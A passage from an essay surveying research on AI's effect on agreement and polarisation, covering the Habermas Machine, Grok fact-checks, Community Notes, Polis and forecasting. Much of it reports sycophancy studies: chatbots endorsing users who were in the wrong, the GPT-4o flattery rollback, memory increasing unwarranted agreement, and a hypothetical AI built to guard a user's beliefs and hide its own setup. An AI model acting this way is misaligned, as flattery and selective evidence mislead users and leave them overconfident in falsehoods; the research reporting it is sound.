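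The experiments also found less agreement than the headlines implied. After the standard conversation with GPT-5.2, average belief was still 66 out of 100, and 77% of those who had leaned toward the theory had not crossed the midpoint. In the GPT-4 experiment, believers disagreed with one another more after the conversation than before, because some had changed their minds and others hadn't. This was partly because the study had admitted only people in the upper half of the scale. All of these believers began on the side the AI was arguing against, so showing that an AI can bring two camps together would also require testing its effect on the other camp.

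### A machine that drafts common ground

For a conspiracy theory, the AI usually has a right answer to move people toward. Whether sixteen-year-olds should vote has no such answer. For questions like this, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind built the "Habermas Machine", which they described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who tied the legitimacy of decisions to free and equal discussion. It works like this:

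1. Each member of a small group, typically five people, privately writes an opinion on the question.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts many candidate statements for the whole group.
3. A second model predicts, from what each person wrote, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule compares the drafts in pairs, using the predicted rankings, and picks a winner.
5. The members read the result and write critiques of it.
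6. The first model writes new drafts that take the critiques into account. The prediction and the vote run again, and the members judge the revised statement.

The voting rule favours compromise. Suppose two of five members want to lower the voting age for all elections, two want to leave it alone, and the fifth wants to try lowering it in local elections first. If the machine counted only first choices, the local trial would come last, with one vote. But if both camps rank the trial second, it beats each of the other options three to two in a head-to-head comparison, because the fifth member is joined by the two who oppose that option.

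In experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants, so this does not show that the machine outperforms professionals. Outside judges also rated its statements as clearer and fairer. Groups moved closer together by about eight percentage points on average, equivalent to a 50–50 split among 100 people becoming 54–46. The main findings held in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members resembled the British population.

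The method has limits. Members never talked to one another, and the machine doesn't check facts, so a group could endorse a statement with a false premise. Liking a statement is also a weaker form of agreement than supporting a policy. All five members might like the statement "We should take young people's views seriously while protecting the integrity of elections," for example, but it wouldn't help a legislator choose a policy.

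### Asking Grok who is right

People on X have been using AI to judge arguments. For *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected nearly 1.7 million English-language fact-check requests that users sent between February and September 2025 to Grok and to Perplexity, an AI search engine with an account on X.

When Grok and Perplexity rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one called the post true and the other called it false. In the remaining third, their verdicts differed less sharply. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64% of the time. According to Wack and Warren's *Fact-check?* (2026), a later version of the study used 188 posts and found almost no gap, with Grok 3 at 57.9% and the humans at 59.3%. If professionals agree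 on only about six posts in ten, a referee that is only as good as they are could not produce full agreement.

Wack and Warren ran their own check on requests from January and February 2026. Among posts that Perplexity's model could settle, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. These figures are much higher partly because they exclude posts that Grok had called mixed. Perplexity judged 60% of the mixed posts it could settle to be accurate. The bots seem to disagree mostly over claims that are half right or badly worded, which are also the claims people argue about. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51% of posts true, so a referee can correct mistaken doubts as well as mistaken beliefs.

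Partisans can react differently to the same AI. In Renault and colleagues' survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, AI fact-checks made beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks usually do. But when the researchers disclosed which AI had written them, Democrats and Republicans reacted differently to Grok's, though not to Perplexity's. Among the bots' users, people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans, and people who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. Even so, both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often. This gives some support to Shulman's hope that each side could hear unwelcome facts from its own AI, at least among people who ask.

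Grok's replies also require more deference from readers than the conversations in the conspiracy experiments did. Only 30% of the answers that Wack and Warren studied named a source or gave a link. Another 60% mentioned unnamed reports or searches, and the rest gave only a verdict. Earlier research they cite found that the replies often reach only small audiences, so a public answer creates less common knowledge than one might think.

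A shared AI that contradicts itself can't bring people to agree either. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts from the first days of the war and found that Grok's answers were often inaccurate and conflicted with one another. Models have improved a lot since June 2025, but they still have the least information to work with on breaking news. AI fact-checks can also mislead people. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) found that an AI's fact-checks lowered belief in true headlines that the AI had wrongly labelled false, and raised belief in false headlines that it was unsure about.

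### Moderate answers and the distance between users

Matthews and Williams's convergence thesis is about ordinary chatbot use, where nobody has told the AI to change anyone's mind. The main evidence for it is John Burn-Murdoch's analysis, in which chatbots nudged simulated users away from the most extreme positions. The analysis draws on the Cooperative Election Study, a survey, according to Language Log.

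Suppose the nudges work on real people as well. Place a left-wing and a right-wing voter at 1 and 9 on a ten-point scale, and let each conversation move a person a fraction m of the way toward the chatbot's own position. The gap between the voters then becomes

new gap = (1 − m) × old gap + m × (distance between the two chatbots' positions)

If both voters use the same chatbot and m is one tenth, one conversation each shrinks the gap between them from 8 points to 7.2. If the left-wing voter uses a chatbot at 3 and the right-wing voter uses one at 6, the gap shrinks to 7.5. If the effects last and add up, seven conversations each with the same chatbot would roughly halve the gap, while the chatbots at 3 and 6 would never bring it below 3. Moderate chatbots that disagree with each other can therefore bring people closer, but no closer than the chatbots are to each other. These results depend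 on m and on how long the nudge lasts, and a study with simulated users can't measure either.

A moderate answer may also not be an accurate one. A middle position may be a sensible compromise on how much to spend on defence, but it would only be a vague answer to the question of whether a vaccine causes a rare side effect.

### What a vote does that a summary can't

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) doubt that AI-generated agreement could settle political disputes, even if people liked it. They want citizens who lose a decision to have a reason to accept it. The losers of a majority vote can recount the votes, but if a language model writes the consensus statement, they can't reproduce the result, and a second run might produce a different one. They also can't rule out that the model was biased or that someone manipulated it with a cleverly worded submission.

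When models summarise what many people have said, they also tend to keep the common points and drop the rare ones. A summary of a public consultation could leave out the one brilliant suggestion, or warnings from the few people who say a policy will seriously harm them. When researchers had models summarise public comments on AI policy for an American agency, the summaries often changed the meaning in subtle but significant ways.

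Lazar and Manuali object most strongly to proposals to train an AI on each citizen's views and let it vote in their place. They argue that this would freeze opinions that might have changed if the citizen had met opponents in person, and that people don't learn to be citizens by delegating the role. They also question machines that write new compromise proposals, because they doubt that politics is short of proposals. They suspect that the machines' statements succeed because they are vague, or because the participants are paid volunteers with little at stake. Under such conditions, they say, traditional democracy would also appear to work well.

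One reply is that large groups can't deliberate without help. If 10,000 people each send a ministry 200 words, reading them all once at a normal pace takes an official about 133 hours, more than three working weeks. A meeting where each of them spoke for a minute would last nearly seven days and nights. Officials therefore already summarise what people say, and they are tired and have opinions of their own. Lazar and Manuali grant this, and think models could become good enough at summarising. But they hold machines to a higher standard, because a minister can question an official, and different officials' biases may cancel out, whereas one model's bias would affect every consultation that uses it.

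Much of the dispute goes away if people make the decision and use AI to draft the options. The Habermas Machine only partly meets this condition. Anyone can check its voting rule, but it uses rankings predicted by a model, so the model influences which drafts members see. With five members, the organisers could ask them to rank the drafts. With 10,000 people and fifty drafts, they would need predictions again, but they could test these against the real rankings of a random sample and publish the error rate. Lazar and Manuali would probably still object to using the result as a binding decision. They are happy for AI to help in the informal debate before such a decision, and mention the conversations about conspiracy theories as a promising example.

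### Long use and hard bargaining

The longest follow-up in these experiments came two months after a single conversation. Nobody has followed people who consulted the same advisor every day for several years, though hundreds of millions now do something like that. Their views might converge, or they might learn to discount the advisor on subjects where it annoys them. It would also be useful to know what happens to agreement after a shared advisor makes a serious public mistake, since people who accepted its facts on trust would have little other reason to believe them.

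There is even less evidence from adversarial settings. Shulman imagined rival governments consulting a neutral AI, and negotiators have reasons to bluff that the volunteers in DeepMind's experiments did not. In the voting-age example, suppose both camps write that they would never accept a local trial. The machine would predict that they rank the trial last, so the trial would lose four to one to either alternative, and "lower it everywhere" would win three to two. The two opponents would get the outcome they like least, partly because of their own bluff.

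Human mediators have made a similar procedure work between enemies. At Camp David in 1978, American officials wrote a draft agreement, collected criticisms from the Egyptians and the Israelis, and revised it about 23 times in 13 days. But the officials could also question both sides in private, and the United States could offer Egypt and Israel aid, which no drafting program can do.

In the closest test with AI, between April and July 2024, Andrew Konya and colleagues used language models and bridging to help about 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders write joint statements, including demands to world leaders. At least 84% of the participants on each side supported the final statements. That is impressive so soon after the attacks of October 2023 and during the war in Gaza. But peacebuilders are the people on each side who most want an agreement, and none of them had the power to sign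 one.

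## Whether personal AI advisors pull people apart

Critics of having many independent AI advisors expect each person to end up with one that confirms what they already think. For example, a woman's chatbot might tell her a vaccine is safe, while her brother's, after a year of hearing his doubts, tells him he is right to wait. There is good evidence that chatbots tend to agree with their users, but much less evidence that having many different chatbots makes this worse.

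### How chatbots learn to agree

A chatbot will probably say yes if you ask whether films are getting longer, and also if you ask whether they are getting shorter, as *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) points out. The usual explanation is feedback training, in which people compare two answers to the same question and developers train the model to give more answers like the preferred one. If people like being agreed with, the model learns to agree.

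Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this explanation on three public collections of such comparisons. In one gathered by Anthropic, people preferred the more validating answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less validating one in 24.9%. The gap was smaller in the second collection and almost vanished in the third, which used raters from five countries. Much of the gap came from people preferring agreement when the user was right, which is not a problem. But when the user was wrong about a moral question or a quarrel, public voters on the site Chatbot Arena favoured the more validating answer by 23 percentage points. The bias is therefore weaker than commonly thought, except on the kind of question people ask a chatbot after a quarrel.

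Developers also use a second AI to score answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude to write scoring guides for admirable values. Its guide for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", which nobody had asked for. They then trained a small model on 20 such guides, one at a time. On average it wrongly agreed 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% after training on guides that stressed the opposite values. The effect is small, and the researchers had picked values that looked likely to cause trouble.

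### The GPT-4o rollback

These pressures combined in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked good alone, including one that rewarded the model for answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs-up reward probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger. OpenAI also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so in general.

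OpenAI did not test its GPT‑4o update for sycophancy before release. Its other tests looked fine, and the small group of customers who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company relied on the customers' response and released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th it had recognised the mistake. It changed the system prompt that night and the next day began restoring the old version, a process that took about 24 hours. OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision and promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at the time at 500 million people a week.

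### Being told you are right

A Reddit user asked whether it was all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular reply said the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. The Decoder reports that GPT-4o, when asked the same question, blamed the park and called the intention to clean up "commendable".

Cheng, Lee and colleagues gave 11 models thousands of requests for personal advice (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, 2026). The models endorsed what the user had done or planned 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 disputes where Reddit users had decided that the person asking was in the wrong, the models took that person's side 51% of the time. The researchers ran the tests between March and August 2025, on models that companies have since replaced.

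The researchers had 800 Americans each discuss a real quarrel from their past for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o. Half got a chatbot instructed to treat their conduct as justified, and the other half got one instructed to treat it as unjustified. The people whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot 8 to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. In two further experiments with imaginary quarrels, the effects on judgment were larger, and telling people that an AI had written the advice did not reduce them.

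These differences are between a chatbot that always approved and one that always disapproved, so some of the gap may come from the second making people feel guiltier than they should. The researchers left out a neutral version because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. The most troubling result seems to be that participants, who hadn't sought flattery, didn't notice it and often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair", about as often as others said so of the critical one.

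### How a careful user can go wrong

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026), a user need not be gullible to end up sure of something false. It can happen even to an ideal reasoner, who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

Suppose a vaccine is safe and a chatbot user starts out undecided about it. In each round she says whether she leans toward "safe" or "dangerous", and her chance of saying "dangerous" equals the probability she currently assigns to it. The chatbot then has two new pieces of evidence and shows her one. Each piece points toward the truth 60% of the time. She knows this but doesn't know that the chatbot chooses which piece she sees. So each piece pointing to danger multiplies her odds of danger by 1.5, and each piece pointing to safety divides them by 1.5.

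Take a chatbot that never lies but always shows her evidence that fits what she just said, if it has any. When she says the vaccine is dangerous, it has something suitable unless both pieces point to safety, which makes 1 − 0.6², or 64% of the time. When she says it is safe, she sees evidence of danger only if both pieces point that way, which happens 16% of the time. If q is her current belief that the vaccine is dangerous, then

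chance that the next evidence points to danger = 0.64q + 0.16(1 − q) = 0.16 + 0.48q

When she is undecided (q = 0.5), 40% of the evidence she sees points to danger, the same as with an impartial chatbot. Once q passes about 71%, she sees more evidence for danger than for safety, which tends to strengthen her mistaken belief. Three misleading pieces in a row at the start are enough to push q past that point. If the conversation goes on long enough, she has about a 15% chance of becoming 99% sure that a safe vaccine is dangerous, compared with under 1% with an impartial chatbot.

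Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each setting. When the chatbot could invent evidence and always did so to please the user, half of the simulated users became convinced of the falsehood. Warning users that the chatbot might be a flatterer greatly reduced the danger but did not eliminate it. If a chatbot invents evidence on nearly every turn to please a warned user, she can detect the flattery. Flattery that relies on selected true facts is harder to detect, and it did more harm to warned users than flattery with invented evidence.

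The user in this model has nobody else to ask. A newspaper, or a second advisor that didn't know her opinion, would give her evidence that the first chatbot had not picked, so the result supports adding sources as much as it supports avoiding personal advisors. The model has only one chatbot, with the same rules for everybody, but users who began with identical beliefs split into confident opposite camps, depending on what they happened to say and see early on.

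### What memory adds

Many chatbots now keep notes about their users and add those notes to the model's input in each new conversation. The model can use them to predict which answers would please a user, even if she hasn't stated an opinion.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks and then gave several models a summary of each student. With the summary, overly agreeable answers to requests for personal advice rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but did not change significantly for GPT-5.1. When two of the models explained political subjects, their explanations leaned further toward a student's views only if the model had guessed those views correctly. One model managed at least a rough guess for 45% of the students, and the other for 71%.

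Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the same thing on a larger scale with invented users. Adding one paragraph about the user raised the rate of unwarranted agreement in all 14 models they tested, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A paragraph about a different person had almost no effect, so the models were responding to a match between the user and the claim.

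*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effects. It tested three commercial products that give a model memory. In each test, a simulated user argued for a mistaken view in one conversation, and the model later answered a question on the subject. On moral questions with a widely agreed answer, GPT-5.2 switched from its correct answer to the user's wrong one 5.7% of the time when it could see the whole earlier conversation, and 41.2% of the time with the memory product Mem0. On science questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% to 3.5%.

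This seems to happen because Mem0 reduces a conversation to a few short statements, mostly things the user said, and drops the assistant's objections. The model then reads the user's mistake as a settled fact about her. When the simulated user had admitted the error, sycophancy with Mem0 fell from 42% to 7%. Bensal and colleagues reduced the problem by also storing what the assistant had said, or by summarising the whole exchange. Their tests don't cover the memory built into ChatGPT or Claude, which may work differently. But if the brother's chatbot has noted only "worries about vaccine safety", a simple fix to the notes could matter more than which company he uses.

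### Whether people choose agreement

People say they want truthful AI, but their ratings don't always match that preference. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 Americans discussed a four-day working week and two other policies with GPT-5.4-mini. Some used the ordinary model, some a version instructed to put accuracy first, and others one of two versions instructed to flatter. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pressing for wrong answers. By the end, the accuracy-first version was still right 82% of the time, the ordinary model 60%, and the less accurate of the flattering versions 9%.

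Participants rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary one (3.7 against 4.3 out of 5). Extra flattery did not significantly improve ratings over the ordinary model, which was already very agreeable. People changed their opinions equally often with every version, but they moved away from the neutral point in 28% of discussions with the ordinary model and 19% with the accurate one. The instructions changed the tone as well as the content, so participants may have disliked the accurate version's tone more than its honesty. If so, a more tactful version could be rated as highly as the others.

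*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments on politics that Steve Rathje and colleagues ran with 3,285 people. Participants discussed subjects such as gun control with an ordinary chatbot, one that validated their view or one that challenged it, according to Tech Policy Press' *What research says about AI sycophancy*. People enjoyed the validating chatbots more. The researchers warn of AI "echo chambers", according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

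Openly partisan chatbots are already available. Gab, a social network popular with the far right, offers a chatbot called Arya, whose hidden instructions, leaked in 2024, told it to oppose vaccines and to believe that accounts of the Holocaust were exaggerated. In 2023 the researcher David Rozado made a right-wing version of an OpenAI model for less than $300, as a demonstration. Truth Social, Donald Trump's network, has a search assistant built on Perplexity's technology, though reporters soon got it to contradict Trump about the 2020 election.

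Reliable user numbers for these products are scarce. The closest thing to a mass-market test is Grok, Musk's alternative to the other leading chatbots, which only 8% of American adults in Pew's survey used. Republicans and people who lean Republican make up a little under half of adults, so even if every Grok user were one of them, fewer than one in five of them would be using it. Price, habit and quality also affect that choice, and Grok often contradicts the right. Still, most people seem to pick a chatbot for reasons other than its politics. People in the experiments preferred agreement when a chatbot supplied it, but that doesn't show they would seek out a chatbot that agrees with them.

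### Asking an AI to guard a belief

Shulman expects some people to seek out AI that protects their beliefs once AI is much more capable. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he noted that hardly anyone wants a service that promises to lie to them, and that even the Soviet party's newspaper called itself *Pravda*, "truth". But when media companies compete, people do prefer news that favors their side. He thinks a believer could accept propaganda if it came with a "fig leaf". For example, a woman who is certain her faith is true might notice that honest AI tends to weaken people's faith, and ask her own AI to manage what she reads and whom she talks to. That AI would reason normally about plumbing but not about religion, and one of its early tasks would be to keep her from thinking about how she had set it up.

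Cheap AI labour also removes an old limit on such projects. Very few scientists will argue that the Earth is 6,000 years old, so creationists have had trouble producing material that looks expert. An AI could write as much of it as they wanted, consistent and well presented.

Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, doubted that many people would want this, since most of those he knows would find it creepy to shut out contrary information. He was more worried about governments, and Shulman agreed this was a danger. A ruling party could score officials for loyalty and use AI to raise the scores, until its future leaders really believed the official line. Shulman contrasted this with Mikhail Gorbachev, who rose to the top of the Soviet system while thinking much of it was terrible. Iran's clerics might notice that some AIs weaken faith and others strengthen it, use the second kind themselves as well, and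 then compete to appear devout. Shulman had only partial remedies, such as warning rulers that they could delude themselves and refusing to sell powerful models to regimes for propaganda, which regimes could get around by using published open-weight models.

He expects honesty to win on balance because people choose it when they can recognise it. Propagandists have to pose as honest, so better methods of checking an AI would expose them. Many readers who enjoy flattery also want a rigorous source, and some of them will switch when the difference becomes clear. The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that people can recognise honesty. Cheng and colleagues' participants couldn't tell a flattering AI from a fair one after eight rounds of conversation without a tool to check.

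### What plurality adds

One reply to the critics is that chatbots give nearly everyone the same default answers, which pull people together. Memory weakens this reply less than it might seem. Place opinions on the ten-point scale from the previous section, with a chatbot whose default position is 5, and let s stand for how far it shifts toward a user it remembers:

chatbot's position = 5 + s × (user's position − 5)

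With s = 0, everyone gets the same answer. At s = 0.25, a left-wing voter at 1 hears a chatbot at 4 and a right-wing voter at 9 hears one at 6. If each conversation moves people a tenth of the way toward what they hear, the gap between them shrinks from 8 points to 7.4 instead of 7.2, so they still converge, but more slowly. A chatbot that mirrors its users exactly (s = 1) leaves the gap unchanged. The gap grows only if the chatbot goes further than its users, by giving them arguments more extreme than their own. Rathje's validating chatbots seem to have done that, but the researchers had told them to validate. Current evidence on memory shows models shifting part of the way toward the user's views.

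The other reply is that a single provider's chatbot can flatter people too. GPT-4o flattered hundreds of millions of people within days, and the users in Chandra's model drifted apart while using one chatbot. A central provider can at least reverse a mistake for everyone at once, as OpenAI did, while nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

Most of the harm in the experiments therefore comes from how companies train and sell chatbots. Training on thumbs-up ratings and trying to keep customers both encourage agreement, however many firms there are. Competition probably adds to the pressure, because a customer who feels insulted can leave, but competing companies' models still differ widely. Before Bhattacharjee and colleagues added any profile, the rates of unwarranted agreement in their 14 models ranged from 0.2% to 48%, with Claude models near the low end.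 A public provider wouldn't face the sales pressure, but a minister who wants to be re-elected also has reasons to avoid telling voters they are wrong.

An open market with cheap, alterable models will always have a few chatbots built to protect a creed, while a single honest provider would never offer one. Today these chatbots seem to be a small part of the market. Preventing them entirely would take an authority with the power to decide which advisors people may consult. In Shulman's worst cases, a government with that power imposes one protected belief on a whole population.

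## Whether tools for distributed judgment work

Only a powerful authority could eliminate the chatbots that protect a creed. People who don't want such an authority hope that better tools will let everyone check what an advisor tells them. Years of results are now available for some of these tools.

### Community Notes

The largest is Community Notes on X, the feature that Forethought wants to extend to the whole web. Early on, a volunteer's note needed 84% of the ratings from other volunteers to be "helpful", a rule that an organised group could exploit. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the bridging algorithm that replaced it. It predicts how each rater will rate each note:

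predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + (fᵤ × fₙ)

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The baseline μ is how readily raters approve of notes in general, iᵤ is how generous this rater is, and iₙ is how helpful the note seems regardless of the rater's viewpoint. fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The algorithm infers these positions from past ratings, without asking raters their politics, and they run roughly from left to right. The product fᵤfₙ is positive when the rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

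The algorithm finds the values that best reproduce all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times heavier on iₙ than on fₙ, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), so a note gets little credit for approval that shared politics can explain. X shows a note to everyone once iₙ reaches 0.40.

Suppose 90 left-wing raters (fᵤ = −1) and 10 right-wing raters (fᵤ = +1) rate two notes. All are equally generous, the baseline is 0.4, and the penalty is small enough to ignore.

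| | Left raters who approve | Right raters who approve | All raters who approve | fₙ | iₙ | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Note B | 100% | 20% | 92% | −0.4 | 0.2 | No |

Note B would win a simple vote. But the formula can reproduce its ratings only with a strong viewpoint term: 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.0 on the left and 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.2 on the right. As a result, iₙ is too low.

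The formula can't tell whether Note B is a partisan jab or an accurate correction that the right refuses to believe. In June 2026 a rumour spread on X that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. An automated news feed had updated his total a minute after his rivals'. He had received 21,870 votes in that count, more than either of them, and a federal prosecutor appointed under Donald Trump called the rumour false. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found 60 notes on 29 posts that had about 25 million views between them. Fifty-one of the notes debunked the claim, and X showed none of them. Most had plenty of ratings, but the camps didn't agree on them. She thinks bridging works very well on scams, miracle cures and fake images, which no party wants to defend.

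### What the notes achieve

*Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that attaching a Community Note to a post on X reduced its later reposts by 46.1%, but its reposts over the post's whole life by only 11.6%. Both figures can be true if about three quarters of the reposts happened before the note arrived. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) puts the median wait for a post's first helpful note at 15.3 hours. An earlier study, *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, found no evidence that the programme had reduced overall engagement with misleading posts, and suggested that the notes came too late.

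Most notes never appear. On 91% of posts where somebody proposed a note, none reached "helpful" status, according to research that *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reviews. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports that 87.9% of health notes never left the queue for more ratings. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of the notes that were displayed later disappeared, more often on health and politics than on other subjects.

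Community Notes volunteers may also write a note confirming that a post is accurate, but, as Wack and Warren explain, X has not let such notes reach "helpful" status since 2022. A reader who wrongly doubts a true post about vaccines therefore gets no help from Community Notes, though Grok might reassure her.

### When AI writes the notes

In September 2025 X began accepting notes written by AI, while leaving the ratings to people. Two studies of these notes seem to conflict. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 31,464 AI notes over seven months and found that X showed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human notes. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) compared notes from their own AI writer with human notes on the same posts, and found that X showed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones.

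Timing explains much of the second result. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so people usually wrote their notes first. Human notes collected a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes, and the algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, and the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all approved of the AI notes more often than the human ones, though by the smallest margin on the right.

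According to R Street, when raters marked an AI note unhelpful, the most common reason was that the post didn't need a note. For example, one AI writer corrected the origin of a cartoon character in a joke. R Street estimates that volunteers spent about 6,900 hours on AI notes they judged unnecessary.

AI's share of the notes has since grown quickly. Indicator, a publication about online deception, found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. By June a single AI system, the Community Writer, was writing 52%. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the programme, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that AI writers have helped raise the daily number of displayed notes by 86%. The Community Writer also wastes less of the volunteers' time, using only 22% of their ratings. It predicts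 which posts will earn a helpful note and deletes its own drafts if early ratings are poor, sometimes after only three.

This increases coverage, but it makes Community Notes a less plural tool. The Community Writer uses two versions of Grok, one trained on what raters liked before, so it resembles the contestants in Buterin's scheme, who win by predicting the jury. If raters share a blind spot, the Community Writer will learn it. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% have only AI notes. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw nothing to add, though some may have stopped looking. People still decide which notes appear, and anyone can download the ratings and rerun the algorithm, which nobody can do with a chatbot's answer.

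### Polis and the Uber dispute

Polis, an open-source discussion tool, applies a similar idea to policy. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's, but they can't reply to one another, which removes most of the reward for provocation. The software groups people who vote alike and draws a map of the groups. To find common ground, it works out a figure for each group,

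(number who agree + 1) / (number who voted + 2)

and multiplies the groups' figures together. Suppose 80 taxi passengers and 20 drivers vote on two statements. The first wins 78 passengers and 2 drivers, or 80% of everyone, and scores 0.96 × 0.14 = 0.13. The second wins 56 passengers and 14 drivers, or 70% of everyone, but scores 0.70 × 0.68 = 0.47, so Polis ranks it higher.

The best-known public use of Polis came in Taiwan in 2015, when officials and volunteer programmers used it to discuss how to regulate Uber. Participants soon split into one group that favoured Uber and another that favoured taxi drivers. Because people could keep adding statements, they began to write ones that might win over the other side. About 95% agreed that the government should use the occasion to push taxi firms to match Uber's quality. Officials then took the main points of agreement into a broadcast meeting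 with Uber, the taxi associations and the ministries.

In 2016 the government created a new class of taxi that could take bookings through apps and did not have to be painted yellow. This gave both groups much of what they had asked for, but the dispute continued. Uber suspended its service in early 2017 after heavy fines, returned a couple of months later by working with car-hire companies, and faced another fight over that arrangement in 2019. The participants had volunteered and did not represent the population, and the ministries did not have to follow them. The exercise improved the list of options, roughly as the Habermas Machine does for small groups, and left the decision to officials.

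### Do human forecasters still add anything?

Forecasting gives a cleaner test of human judgment than notes or policy. The Forecasting Research Institute's continuous contest, ForecastBench, compares language models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. In October 2025 the superforecasters had an average squared error of 0.081, and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. Models had already overtaken the general public. The institute's trend line projected that they would catch up with the superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Much stronger models than GPT-4.5 have come out since, so the best human forecasters may no longer be ahead.

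People can still be useful after AI overtakes them, if they make different mistakes. Let a be the AI's average squared error, h the human crowd's, and D the average squared difference between their forecasts. The simple average of the two then has an error of

(a + h)/2 − D/4

Suppose the scores were reversed, with the AI at 0.081 and the people at 0.101. Averaging the two forecasts would beat the AI alone only if D were above 0.04, meaning the forecasts typically differed by more than 20 percentage points. Giving the people a small weight instead of half would help if the typical difference were above 14 points. Below that, giving them any weight would make the forecast worse.

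In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues found that the combined forecasts of 12 language models were about as accurate as those of a crowd of 925 people on 31 questions. Two of the models improved by 17% to 28% after seeing the crowd's median forecast, but averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better still. The models dated from 2023, so human forecasts probably contribute less now. They still matter, because some models in ForecastBench receive the current price on a prediction market, which mostly reflects the bets of human traders.

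Schoenegger, Philip Tetlock and others also tested whether AI makes people better forecasters. They gave 991 people an AI assistant to consult on six questions. A good assistant and one told to be overconfident and ignore base rates both improved accuracy by between 24% and 28%, compared with a weaker model that offered no forecasts. When the researchers left out one odd question, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%. Talking a question through with an AI seems to help even when its advice is poor, at least if people treat it as advice.

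### Answers and hints

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (PNAS, 2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested whether people keep any of that benefit when the AI is gone. They studied nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish secondary school over four maths sessions. One group practised with a tool much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used a tutor that had the correct solutions, a list of common mistakes written with teachers, and instructions to give hints but not answers. A third had only books and notes.

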